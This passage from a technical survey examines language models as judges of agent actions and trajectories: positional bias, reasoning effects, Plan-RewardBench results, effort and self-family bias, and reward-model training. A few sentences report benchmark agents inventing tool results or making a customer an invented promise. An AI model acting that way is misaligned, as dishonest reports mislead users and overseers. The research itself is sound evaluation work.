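| with guiding questions | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| with all the rules | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| with rules for legal actions | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| with history | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The biggest gain came in HierarchyCraft, where worked examples raised Llama 70B's score from 0.51 to 0.93. The starting score is probably too low, though, and the examples may have added about 12 to 17 points rather than 42, judging by the model's results on other sets of states. On average, examples made almost no difference to Llama 70B in the other four games where Li and Zhong tried them.

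Guiding questions cut Llama 70B's score for comparing two moves in Cliff Walking from 0.77 to 0.47, but raised the share of cells where it named an optimal move from 73% to 92%. One possible explanation is that the model worked out its preferred move and gave that as its answer even when it wasn't one of the two options, which would count as wrong. Li and Zhong don't say how many of the comparison answers were unusable.

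The reasoning models gained more reliably from examples and guiding questions. Averaged over the five games, QwQ improved by about 5 points with either one, while R1 improved by about 1 point with examples and 2 with guiding questions. Li and Zhong conclude that guiding questions help reasoning models less than examples do, but the two helped about equally on preferences. R1 had no room to improve in Cliff Walking and very little in Door Key, where it already scored 0.98. It improved most with guiding questions in Four Rooms (0.75 to 0.81) and ALFWorld (0.83 to 0.88).

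Differences of a few points may be due to chance. QwQ scored 0.91 in one run of Cliff Walking and 0.95 in another, apparently with the same prompt.

The rules mattered most in Cliff Walking. Llama 70B scored 0.53 without them and 0.77 with them, QwQ rose from 0.71 to 0.95, and R1 rose from 0.85 to 1.00, while Llama 8B stayed near 0.5. The numbering of the grid is probably part of the reason. Rows count from the top, so moving up from (1, 5) leads to (0, 5), but a reader used to school graphs would expect (2, 5). Without the rules, a model can't work out by reasoning which convention the game uses.

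A history could reveal the convention, because it shows where earlier moves led. It seems to have done so for R1, which named the best next cell 84% of the time with a history and 52% without one. But R1's preference score stayed at 0.85, and the other models' scores didn't improve either. A history helped QwQ and Llama 70B in HierarchyCraft. On the robot arm, it lowered both Llama scores by 13 or 14 points and raised R1's from 0.56 to 0.67. The image judges in Door Key split by size in a similar way. With a history, Qwen 32B rose from 0.52 to 0.72, while Qwen 7B fell from 0.39 to 0.22.

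### Why a long prompt can hurt a small model

Li and Zhong suggest that the added complexity confuses small models, and one of their results supports this well. Llama 8B got worse at naming the best action in HierarchyCraft as they added more correct rules to the prompt. It succeeded in 58% of states with no rules, 46% with the rules for the legal actions, and 30% with all the rules.

Few of the game's actions are legal at any one time, so most of the full rulebook is irrelevant to a given decision. Because a model's attention weights add up to one, the extra text takes weight away from the relevant lines unless the model is good at ignoring it. Larger models seem to be better at this, although even R1 did slightly better with the short rules (0.92) than with the long ones (0.87).

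Guiding questions add a different risk, because each answer feeds into the next. If the verdict depends on five answers, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time will get all five right only 59% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that gets each one right 98% of the time. The same questions can therefore help one model and hurt another. A longer answer also gives a small model more chances to break the required format.

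Llama 8B's score on HierarchyCraft preferences was already near chance, so it had little room to fall. In Door Key, its score fell from 0.66 to 0.50 with examples and to 0.53 with guiding questions. A designer who has to use a small judge might do better with a prompt that includes only the rules for the two actions being compared.

### Turning reasoning on and off in the same model

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They used three small models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each can use the same weights to answer with or without reasoning first. The models compared pairs of written answers from RewardBench and saw every pair in both orders.

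Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 points at all three sizes. The next table breaks down the result for the 4B model and shows the share of pairs on which it made the same choice in both orders.

| Part of RewardBench | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Same choice in both orders, off | Same choice in both orders, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
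| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 76.4% | 96.4% |

The reasoning part consists of maths and code, where a judge can check each step. The share of flips fell from about 24% to 4% there but didn't change in ordinary chat.

Fewer flips explain only some of the gain in accuracy. When a judge flips on a pair, it is right in one of the two orders, so its accuracy over both orders is s × a + (1 − s)/2, where s is the share of pairs on which it keeps its choice and a is its accuracy on those pairs. The figures for maths and code give an a of about 85% with reasoning off and 98% with it on. If only s had changed, accuracy would have risen to about 84%. So roughly 7 of the 19 points came from fewer flips and 12 from higher accuracy on the pairs where the judge kept its choice. This split is approximate because Jayarao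 and colleagues measured consistency on a sample of the pairs.

For the 4B model, reasoning took only 1.8 times as much computation as answering directly, on average. Seven worked examples took 8.2 times as much and added only 4.5 points. Taking the best of several answers tripled the computation and added less than one point. This suggests that the benefit of reasoning comes from working through the comparison, and that spending the same computation on repeated guesses can't provide it.

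The ratio might be less favourable for an agent. A RewardBench judge has to read two long answers whether it reasons or not, and that reading is a good part of its work. A Cliff Walking prompt is short, so a long chain of reasoning would add proportionally more. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) counts tokens instead, comparing Qwen3 judges of up to 8B parameters with reasoning on and off. It also finds that reasoning has less room to improve larger judges, because they are already more accurate without it.

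Reasoning did not help everywhere. On the safety questions, the 4B model scored 95.3% with a written list of criteria and 87.7% by reasoning. A judge can't deduce a policy it hasn't been given, and R1 may have been cautious near the cliff for a similar reason.

With reasoning on, the smallest judge, a 0.6B model, still scored below 50% on hard chat and safety. But its score on maths and code rose from 52% to 70%, so reasoning can help even a weak model when it is able to do the individual steps.

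Reasoning also made the 4B judge's verdicts less sensitive to irrelevant changes. When Jayarao and colleagues added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the verdict stayed the same 92% of the time with reasoning and 87% without. When they padded the worse answer with extra words, it stayed the same 83% of the time with reasoning and 74% without.

The study's baseline is a model that skips its reasoning, while Li and Zhong's Llama models wrote theirs out in ALFWorld, which limits how well the two can be compared. The 10 points measure the value of reasoning over not reasoning, and an ordinary model told to think step by step may gain some of that value too.

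### A preference for the last answer

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* that reasoning models favour whichever answer comes last. They compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a 70B model trained on R1's outputs with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from. They also tested GPT-4o as a judge. In four of their datasets, people had marked one answer in each pair as better.

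R1 leaned towards the second answer. On one dataset, it agreed with people 60% of the time when the answer they preferred came first and 85% when it came second. V3, which is not a reasoning model, leaned much more strongly towards the second answer, with 39% and 93% agreement on the same dataset. Averaged over all four datasets, R1 chose the second answer about 56% of the time and V3 about 67%.

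The comparison gives no reason to attribute R1's positional bias to reasoning. If anything, the reasoning model in the DeepSeek family is less biased. The other pair is harder to interpret. On that first dataset, Llama 3.3 clearly favoured the first answer, while the model trained on R1's outputs slightly favoured the second, so the training seems to have changed the direction of the bias as well as its size.

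Wang, Lou and colleagues suspect that the models treat whatever comes later as a more considered conclusion, because their training texts put the reasoning before the answer. To test this, they inserted a phrase like "wait, let me think about it" between the two answers. The DeepSeek models then favoured the later answer more. V3 did so too, which again suggests that the cause is the training text rather than reasoning itself.

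On factual questions, position hardly affected R1's accuracy. The researchers used multiple-choice questions with ten options and put the correct one first or last. In chemistry, R1 got 92% right when the correct option came first and 91% when it came last. V3 got 57% and 37%, so on these questions it favoured the beginning of the list, whereas with pairs it favoured the second option.

R1 is probably steady because it can answer the questions correctly. The 70B model trained on R1's outputs is also a reasoning model, but it got only 25% and 29% of the chemistry questions right, which doesn't suggest resistance to bias.

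Telling the judges about positional bias had little effect. On one human-preference dataset, a prompt to ignore position narrowed R1's gap between the two orders from 4 points to 1. A general instruction to reflect on its own biases widened the gap to 8 points, and five examples of unbiased judging widened it to 16. These datasets are small and the starting gap was narrow, so the first two changes may be noise. The third suggests that examples can worsen positional bias in reasoning models too.

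### When written reasoning makes the order matter more

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a much less encouraging result in four small models. They asked each model to choose between two investments, described by expected return and risk. The model had to answer "A" or "B" immediately in the main experiment, but explained its reasoning first in a further test.

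They measured the lean with a coefficient, α, in the equation

Δu = α + θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR

Here Δu is the log-odds of choosing the first option, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing it and the probability of choosing the second. Δμ is the difference between the two expected returns, and ΔR is the difference in a measure of risk. α is the advantage an option gets just from coming first, after accounting for return and risk. It is zero if position has no effect and negative if the second option has the advantage. If the two investments are equally good, the probability of choosing the first is 1/(1 + e^(−α)).

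| Model | α, immediate answer | Chance of choosing the first of two equals | α, with reasoning | Chance of choosing the first of two equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 54% | 2.628 | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 59% | 1.520 | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 67% | 2.134 | 89% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | 58% | −1.141 | 24% |

The effect of position grew in all four models, and in Qwen 3 8B it changed direction.

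Some of this growth might only reflect more decisive answers. A model that has just argued for option A will give "A" a probability near 1, which enlarges every effect measured in log-odds, including those unrelated to position. Buchanan and Foster also report how strongly each model responded to an extra percentage point of return, and dividing α by that figure gives the extra return needed to offset the position effect. For Llama 8B, this rises from about 4.5 percentage points to 14. For Gemma it rises from 3 to 8, for Ministral from 4 to 6, and for Qwen from 1 to 2 in the opposite direction. The position effect therefore grew relative to the effect of content, but by less than the raw coefficients did.

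Qwen's change of sign deserves less weight because its α without reasoning was 0.305 on one carefully chosen set of investments but averaged −0.99 over ten random sets. The sign of α depends on which questions the model gets, so a single value describes the model poorly.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that writing out an argument can lead a model to stick with an early impression or rationalize it. A small model that starts by discussing option A may find something good about it and never consider option B as carefully. They didn't examine the written arguments, so this is a guess.

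In ALFWorld, Llama 8B reasoned step by step and strongly favoured the first action. In the investment task, the same model showed almost no positional bias until it had to explain its answer. The instruction to think step by step may therefore have caused some of the bias that Li and Zhong measured in ALFWorld. Repeating the ALFWorld questions and having the model answer immediately would be an easy way to find out.

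None of this contradicts Jayarao and colleagues. Their models used a reasoning mode that Alibaba had trained, while Buchanan and Foster asked ordinary chat models for an explanation. The questions also differed, since most choices between a safer and a more profitable investment have no right answer.

### The models of 2026

Newer models are still sensitive to order. In April 2026, Lech Mazur launched a benchmark for positional bias in which each judge compares two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compares them again in the opposite order. According to a thread by @LechMazur (2026), the median model flipped on 45% of the pairs where it gave decisive answers, and GPT-5.4 flipped on 66%, more than any other model. *Ingest*, a set of notes on the benchmark's published data, lists 193 pairs of stories and 10,422 answers, which works out to 27 judges.

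A judge that tossed a coin each time would flip on half the pairs. GPT-5.4 flipped on 66%, so it must have favoured one position. A judge that ignored the stories would have to choose the same position about 78% of the time to flip that often.

The two stories in the benchmark are nearly identical and neither is the right answer, so a judge could reasonably pick either. The benchmark shows how a judge chooses when it has almost no basis for a preference. The 66% figure does not estimate how often GPT-5.4 would flip on a choice between a fast action and a slow one.

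Positional bias is smaller on more varied material. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, and measures how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer is from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19. Reasoning models and the most capable models generally had the least bias. The study had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, all of which reason before answering, would be within 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was, at 3.8. Models in the same family can also differ widely, as Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points. The measure misses bias when a judge favors the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, because the two cancel out.

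*Tampered ML* (2026) is closer to the case of two actions because each comparison has a right answer. Judges see a research design and a deliberately damaged copy, and must pick the sound one. The more capable models chose correctly more than 86% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 92.0%, even though its positional bias was among the most visible. If that figure averages both orders, the model changed its choice when the order was swapped on at most 16% of pairs, since each change makes one of the pair's two answers wrong.

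Even on pairs that they judged correctly in both orders, several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound design came second. Weighting labels by a judge's stated confidence would therefore reintroduce the position effect, including on pairs that pass a swap test.

Two other studies found conflicting results on tasks less similar to judging. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to find an answer in one of several documents. Reasoning models' accuracy varied less with the position of that document. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tests for biases known from human psychology, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The reasoning model was not less biased than its non-reasoning relative in any of the four model families. On average, reasoning models were slightly more biased, but the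 difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and with only 30 test items the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tests models on medical questions, which have right answers, and adds cues that favour one option's position in the list. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 90% when the cue pointed to a wrong answer and 86% without a cue, while ChatGPT 5 scored 94% and 93%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% when the cue pointed to a wrong answer but only 80% when it pointed to the right one, as though it were avoiding the suggested position. The paper treats accuracy as broadly stable, which is fair for Claude and ChatGPT but overstates Gemini's stability.

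### Questions a judge can work out

Reasoning seems to help most when it gives the judge a basis for choosing that doesn't depend on the order of the options. In Cliff Walking, a judge can count the steps left after each move, and the counts are the same whichever move is listed first. A judge comparing two nearly identical stories has nothing to count, so more reasoning mostly produces more arguments.

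In Buchanan and Foster's study, position decided more of the immediate answers when the two investments were closer in attractiveness. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, seven models made 1,260 comparisons in both orders, and position never decided the result. Position decided 14% of the choices when a higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% when the two investments were about equally attractive. The models didn't need reasoning in the easy cases because one option was clearly better.

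One action is always better in the pairs that Li and Zhong scored, but a judge usually has to trace the routes to see which. A model that can do this finds the comparison easy, which is probably why R1 was perfect in Cliff Walking. A model that can't is in much the same position as a judge comparing two identical stories. In ALFWorld, the existence of a right answer did not help Llama 8B.

The length of the calculation therefore matters, which may be why even R1 did worse in Four Rooms, where the routes are longer. Reasoning also can't supply facts hidden from the judge, as in ALFWorld, or determine what the designer wants when the prompt leaves the goal vague.

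A designer can make the question easier by asking the judge to write down how many steps would remain after each action, then give a verdict. Those two numbers are also easy to check against a simulator, unlike a bare verdict of "FIRST".

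## Can models compare whole trajectories as well as single actions?

Models probably compare whole trajectories less accurately than single actions, although nobody seems to have tested one judge on both kinds of comparison in the same tasks. In Li and Zhong's two text games, DeepSeek's R1 picked the better action 83% and 89% of the time. In a benchmark of complete attempts at tool-using tasks, R1 picked the better attempt 69% of the time, and the best judge scored 70%. Besides the difference in length, the correct action in Li and Zhong's games depends only on speed, whereas the better complete attempt usually depends on success, safety and honesty as well.

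### Speed is easy to measure once an attempt is over

A judge of a single action has to predict what will follow it. After an attempt has ended, the steps are on record, and if two attempts both reached the goal, a program can find the faster one by counting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the efficiency of a successful attempt as

η = L* / L

where L is the number of actions the agent took and L* is the length of the shortest successful attempt. If an agent at (1, 5) in Cliff Walking goes up and then makes no further mistakes, it takes 10 steps where 8 would do, so its efficiency is 0.8. A failed attempt scores 0, however close the agent came to the goal.

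In a game like this, where each step has a reward of −1 and moves always have their intended effect, the same count can be worked out from the single actions. The advantage of an action is minus the number of steps it wastes, and the advantages along a successful trajectory add up to L* − L. Here one move has an advantage of −2 and the rest have 0. A judge that could measure the advantage of every action could therefore compare two successful attempts without reading either as a whole. A preference label isn't enough for this because it leaves out the size of the difference.

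Fewer steps can also take more time. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models as coding agents. V4 Pro made fewer tool calls (requests to programs such as a file editor) than V4 Flash, 1,302 compared with 1,548, but took longer, 18,987 seconds compared with 10,973. Each passed the automatic checks on 28 of 32 runs. The difference in calls could easily be due to chance, but the difference in time probably isn't.

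A designer needs a judge mainly for what a program can't count, such as whether an attempt succeeded and how much a false report to the user should weigh against a quick finish. A prompt in *PilotRL* (2025) has the judge give one score from 0 to 100 for success and efficiency together, with 90 and above reserved for attempts that complete the task with no redundant actions. A middling score doesn't show whether the agent was slow or left something undone. The comparison prompt in *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) lists efficiency separately, and tells the judge to favour significant progress in fewer steps and to penalise loops heavily.

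Reading whole attempts is hard for both people and models. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, an attempt can have hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. The judge has to decide which subgoal each step was for and whether the step made progress, which depends on everything the agent did before. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked experienced annotators only to check errors that a model had already flagged, and this still took about 20 minutes per attempt in customer support and 30 in data analysis. By comparison, the contractors who compared short video clips for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds per pair.

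### How Plan-RewardBench makes its pairs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of attempts by agents that use software tools. Both attempts in a pair answer the same request with the same tools available. There are four families of task:

- complex planning (484 pairs), where the agent has to carry out several subtasks
- error recovery (361 pairs), where a tool fails or returns nothing
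- irrelevant or unavailable tools (275 pairs), where the agent should answer directly or admit that it lacks the means
- safety refusal (51 pairs), where the agent should turn down a harmful request

Most of the worse attempts came from various models making ordinary mistakes on the tasks. Others came from fixed rules that damaged an attempt, for example by dropping a budget limit, inserting an unnecessary tool call or repeating a failed call unchanged. The rest came from a language model slightly changing the text of a very good attempt, for example so that the agent relied on an outdated instruction. These rewrites keep every tool call and result, so comparing one with its original does not test a judge's ability to assess speed.

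The labels also come from models. A panel of judges scored each attempt from 1 to 5 using written criteria for its family, and the researchers took the median. They paired high-scoring attempts with lower-scoring ones, had a model compare each pair directly, and kept the pair only if this comparison agreed with the scores. The labelling models were Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Neither generated attempts or was among the models tested.

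Two people then independently compared the attempts in 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.86 for safety refusal, 0.81 for irrelevant tools and 0.75 for error recovery. It was lowest, at 0.71, for planning, the family where wasted steps matter most. If both annotators chose each side half the time, a kappa of 0.71 means they agreed on about 86% of pairs. The kappas show that people give fairly stable answers to the question, but they don't measure whether the models' labels match those answers.

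### What the judges scored

The table gives the accuracy of seven judges. The planning columns cover easier tasks with a single request and harder tasks in which the user sends several messages. The average covers all seven groups in the benchmark, including two planning groups that the table omits.

| Judge | Planning, single request, easy | Planning, several messages, hard | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Irrelevant tools | Average |
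|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 85% | 69% | 74% | 56% | 64% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 62% | 67% | 75% | 60% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 48% | 67% | 78% | 76% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 65% | 68% | 73% | 59% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 46% | 69% | 85% | 70% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77% | 60% | 69% | 57% | 60% | 67.4% |
| Llama 8B | 57% | 36% | 52% | 50% | 50% | 50.7% |

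The first five judges' averages are within two points of each other, but their strengths differ widely. GPT-5 beat Qwen-Plus by 29 points on safety refusal and lost by 23 on the hard planning tasks. The planning group has only 73 pairs, so GPT-5's 46% there can't be distinguished from guessing. Qwen-Plus and R1 had generated some of the attempts, and GPT-5 had written some of the small edits, which could have raised or lowered their scores.

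Model size made little difference, since Qwen3 4B came within three points of the best judge. *AgentJudgeBench*, a set of 3,808 tool-calling tasks, gave a similar result. Without a reference answer, all its judges scored between 77% and 82% accuracy on the hard tasks, whatever their size.

Reasoning didn't give an overall advantage either. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored 68.6% and the non-reasoning version 69.5%. The reasoning version did better on safety refusal (79% against 66%) and irrelevant tools (67% against 60%), but 11 or 12 points worse on both groups of single-request planning. The pattern from the grid games didn't carry over, perhaps because a judge can calculate the length of a route on a grid but can't calculate which of two plans is better.

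Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its score is the average of the two, so a judge that always chose the first attempt would score 50%. Averaging keeps positional bias from inflating a score but hides how often the order changed the verdict. A judge with 70% accuracy could have changed its choice on anywhere from none to 60% of the pairs. Reward models that score each attempt separately avoid this problem, and the best of them did about as well, at 69.2%.

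Even 70% accuracy can be useful. In a separate function-calling test, Wang, Hu and colleagues had an agent attempt each task four times and let a judge select one attempt. Random selection scored 49.3, and always selecting the best attempt would have scored 61.5. Using Qwen-Plus as the judge raised the score to 55.1, nearly half of the possible gain, while using Llama 8B raised it only to 49.4.

### The pairs with redundant calls

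Some of the planning pairs come close to testing whether a model can tell which attempt finishes faster. The scoring criteria define a tool call as redundant if it repeats, with the same inputs, an earlier successful call that already returned the information. Retries after an error and refreshes requested by the user don't count. An attempt that is otherwise correct scores 5 with no redundant calls, 4 with one or two, and 3 with many. Two attempts scored 5 and 4 may therefore differ only by one or two redundant calls.

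Redundant calls are among the most common faults in the worse planning attempts. But Wang, Hu and colleagues report accuracy by family, not by fault, and the planning scores in the table also cover invented facts, wrong inputs and missed subtasks. So the scores don't show how often the judges recognised the attempt without redundant calls.

Their definition of redundancy also doesn't cover every way an agent can be slow. It includes looking up the same order twice but not consulting five different sources when one would have been enough. In Cliff Walking, that would be like penalising a repeated step but not a long detour.

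These criteria put honesty before speed, so an attempt with an invented tool result scores 1 however quick it was. Kolobov and colleagues' ranking for climbers on Everest similarly puts speed second, after the chance of success.

The judges' other errors cast doubt on whether they handle redundancy well. In the irrelevant-tools family, they often marked down a direct answer and preferred an agent that made needless tool calls. Wang, Hu and colleagues call this an "effort bias" and suggest the models have learned to equate tool use with helpfulness. In error recovery, judges tended to reward an agent for retrying even when it repeated the exact call that had just failed. The researchers don't give counts for either pattern, but both amount to preferring the slower attempt.

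### Does a longer record make the judge worse?

Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench stayed fairly level for inputs under 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. A judge comparing two attempts has to read both, which doubles the length of the input.

The drop is probably based on few pairs. In the planning groups, the longest attempts have about 18,000 tokens, so a pair can exceed 32,000 only if both attempts are near that maximum. The group with the longest average attempts has about 13,000 tokens per pair. Accuracy drops less when length is measured in conversation turns. The language-model judges scored 60% on attempts with up to 5 turns, 72% with 16 to 20, and 66% with more than 30. The shortest attempts come mainly from the irrelevant-tools family, which is hard for reasons other than length.

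*AgentProcessBench* (2026), in which judges mark each step of an attempt as right or wrong, also shows lower accuracy on long attempts. On the longest quarter of attempts, judges were 4 to 13 points less accurate per step and 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first error. Finding the first error matters for a judge of speed because it shows where the agent left a good route. One version of Gemini lost much less accuracy on long attempts with reasoning turned on than with it off.

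Leaving out part of the record helps only up to a point. Wang, Gu and colleagues varied how many screenshots a judge saw of a smartphone task while keeping the total number of pixels the same. GPT-5-mini correctly judged whether the task had succeeded 84% of the time from the final screenshot alone, 90% from 12 screenshots, 91% from 48 smaller ones and 87% from 192 very small ones.

### Checking the steps or checking the result

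A judge that sees only the outcome can't detect wasted steps. Mohammadi (2026) showed this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk, where a script produced 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one inserted fault each. In 50 of the faulty runs, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, but its final reply to the customer was the same as in the correct run.

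Mohammadi first showed a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model only the request and the reply. The model flagged many runs in which a fault had left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When told to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults, including every repeated lookup, and none of the 100 correct runs.

That result comes from favourable conditions, because the prompt included the desk's written procedure and the repeated lookup replaced a required step. A judge could therefore find the fault by noticing that the agent never read the policy. An extra lookup in an otherwise complete run would better test whether a judge notices wasted effort. The instruction also did little to help the judge catch dishonesty. The step-checking judge flagged only 18% of another 50 runs in which the agent made the customer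 an invented promise.

Llama 3.1 8B, with the same instruction to check each step, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every correct one, so it couldn't tell them apart. Stronger judges do better but still often give poor reasons. In *Counsel*, annotators agreed with about 88% of the error locations the best judge flagged, but with only about 65% of its explanations. They reviewed only flagged steps, so these figures don't count the errors the judge missed.

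### Success labels and optimality labels

Wang, Gu and colleagues collected data that could test judges on efficiency, but nobody appears to have used it for that. They asked annotators to assess 931 attempts at smartphone tasks for success, optimality, side effects and repeated cycles of actions. However, they scored the judges only on success, left optimality and efficiency to future work, and released only the success labels.

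One of the judging methods they tested asks the model whether the agent's actions were optimal and whether it got stuck in a loop, but they used only its answer about success. In their own method, they tell the judge to assess whether the agent achieved the goal, "not the path taken". Extra actions after reaching the goal don't count against the agent unless they undo the result. The accuracies of 76% to 91% are therefore no evidence that the judges can recognise the quicker attempt.

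Such a judge could still help find the quicker attempt if it decided which attempts succeeded and a designer then counted the steps in those it approved. Mistaken approvals would be especially harmful because an agent that gives up early takes few steps. If the judge approved that agent's failed attempt, it would often be ranked as faster than a real success.

### Do judges prefer longer attempts?

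*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a direct test in which the judge chooses between a correct trajectory and a copy damaged in a known way. The nine kinds of damage include changing an input to a tool, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and cutting the attempt off halfway. Another adds redundant repeated steps, and the share of these pairs on which the judge chooses the padded copy measures its bias towards longer attempts.

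KC describes this test but reports no results for trajectories. The published results come from a similar test on written answers, with one small judge, Qwen2.5 7B. When the worse answer was padded with repeated sentences, the judge preferred it 7.5% of the time in English, 17.5% in both Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. These rates are all well below the 50% expected from guessing. Each is based on 40 judgements, so the judge made 3 mistakes in English and 10 in Hindi.

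This is weak evidence about agents, because repeated sentences are easy to spot, while each step of a detour can look sensible on its own. The trajectory test would share this limitation, since it adds repeated steps to the end of an attempt, after the agent has finished.

Another of the nine kinds of damage removes a step from the middle of the trajectory, and the original is still labeled as better. If the question were about speed, that label could be wrong, because the shorter copy would be faster if the agent didn't need the missing step.

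### Swapping the places of two coding agents

AgentLens covers 16 coding tasks, each with two simulated users, one relaxed and one irritable, so every agent makes 32 attempts. A judge can compare two agents on five criteria, including the end result and the use of tools. Podivilov and colleagues ran some of these comparisons in both orders. A positive score means that the agent listed second did better, on a scale from −1 to 1, so a judge unaffected by order would give opposite scores in the two orders. For agents A and B, they calculate

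- effect = (s(A, B) − s(B, A))/2
- residual = (s(A, B) + s(B, A))/2

The judge's score combines an effect, which is the difference between the agents, and a residual, which depends on which agent is shown first. When the judge compared end results from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and its smaller Haiku 4.5, the score was −0.39 with Opus first and 0.35 with Opus second. This gives an effect of −0.37, in favour of Opus, and a residual of −0.02. Across all five criteria, and in a second comparison between two runs of the same model, the residual never exceeded 0.04 in either direction.

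The procedure may explain much of this stability. Before each comparison, the judge received a separate written review of each attempt, with instructions to rely mainly on those reviews. For one criterion, avoidable mistakes, the prompt also says that order must not matter and has the judge add up penalty points for each agent and look up the score in a fixed table. This leaves little for the order to influence, so a judge that simply reads two long attempts and picks one might be less stable.

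Positional biases in opposite directions on different tasks could also cancel out here, as they could for Llama 70B in ALFWorld. Suppose the judge gives whichever agent is shown second 0.4 in both orders on one task and −0.4 in both orders on another. Its preferred agent changes with the order on both tasks, but the average residual is zero. Podivilov and colleagues report only averages, so the number of tasks on which the verdict changed is unknown.

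KC's results for written answers are a real example of this. In English, the judge chose the undamaged answer only 7 percentage points more often when it came first, but its verdict changed with the order on 37 of 100 pairs. If it never declared a tie, it chose the first answer in both orders on 22 pairs and the second in both orders on 15, and the average shows only the difference of 7. In Swahili, the judge favoured the second answer by 8 points on average, and its verdict changed on 52 of 100 pairs.

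This cancellation does little harm when the goal is to rank two agents over many tasks. But it doesn't help someone who uses each verdict as a separate label, because the presentation order still decided the label for every pair whose verdict changed.

### A preference for the judge's own family

Podivilov and colleagues also tested whether judges favour agents built on related models. They had GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 each judge the same attempts by a GPT-5.5 agent and a Sonnet 4.6 agent. The judges picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the other's. If the judges had disagreed at random, these two outcomes would have been about equally common.

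| Criterion | Each judge preferred its own family | Each judge preferred the other family |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 11 | 0 |
| End result | 7 | 3 |
| Use of tools | 7 | 2 |
| Following instructions | 3 | 2 |
| Avoidable mistakes | 1 | 0 |

The pattern is clearest for the most subjective criterion, how pleasant the agent was to work with. Tool use is the criterion closest to efficiency because it covers futile calls, but nine disagreements are too few to establish a bias. The judges almost never disagreed about avoidable mistakes, perhaps because they had to add up points, or because the scoring table turns small differences into ties.

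These disagreements don't show which judge was wrong, since the comparisons have no independent correct answer. A model may favour related models' work because it has learned the same standards for good work. The average again hides the disagreements, because both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent overall. The researchers used GPT-5.4 as the judge for their main ranking of agents, which could have favoured the GPT-5.5 agent, but Opus 4.7 still came first.

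Wang, Gu and colleagues found that judges of smartphone tasks did not consistently favour agents from their own model family. They compared how often each judge wrongly approved failures by its own family's agent and by other agents, after adjusting for other judges' verdicts on the same agents. The Qwen judge's rate of wrong approvals was 8.8 points lower for its own family. GPT-5-mini's rate was 2.1 points higher for its own family, a difference that could be due to chance. The two studies may differ because judging whether a phone task succeeded depends less on taste than judging whether an agent was pleasant to work with.

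## What happens to an agent trained on these comparisons?

An agent can learn a task well from a judge that is often wrong, as long as the mistakes are random. Mistakes that follow a pattern do more harm, because the agent learns the pattern along with the task. A judge that favours the second option can cause either kind of mistake, depending on how the designer orders the two options in each pair.

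### From pairs to a reward

Training usually runs in a loop:

1. The agent acts for a while, and a program records what happens.
2. The program draws pairs of states, actions or stretches of behaviour from the record.
3. The judge says which item in each pair is better.
4. The program fits a reward model to the judge's answers.
5. The agent practises, using the reward model's scores as its reward.
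6. The program collects new attempts and starts again.

Step 4 normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that Brocai and Becker used to rank texts. With the reward model's scores r(a) and r(b) in place of the texts' strengths, the predicted probability that the judge prefers a is

P = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

For stretches of behaviour, each score is usually the sum of the rewards for the individual steps. Let y be 1 if the judge chose a, 0 if it chose b, and 0.5 for a tie. The loss for one pair is

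L = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

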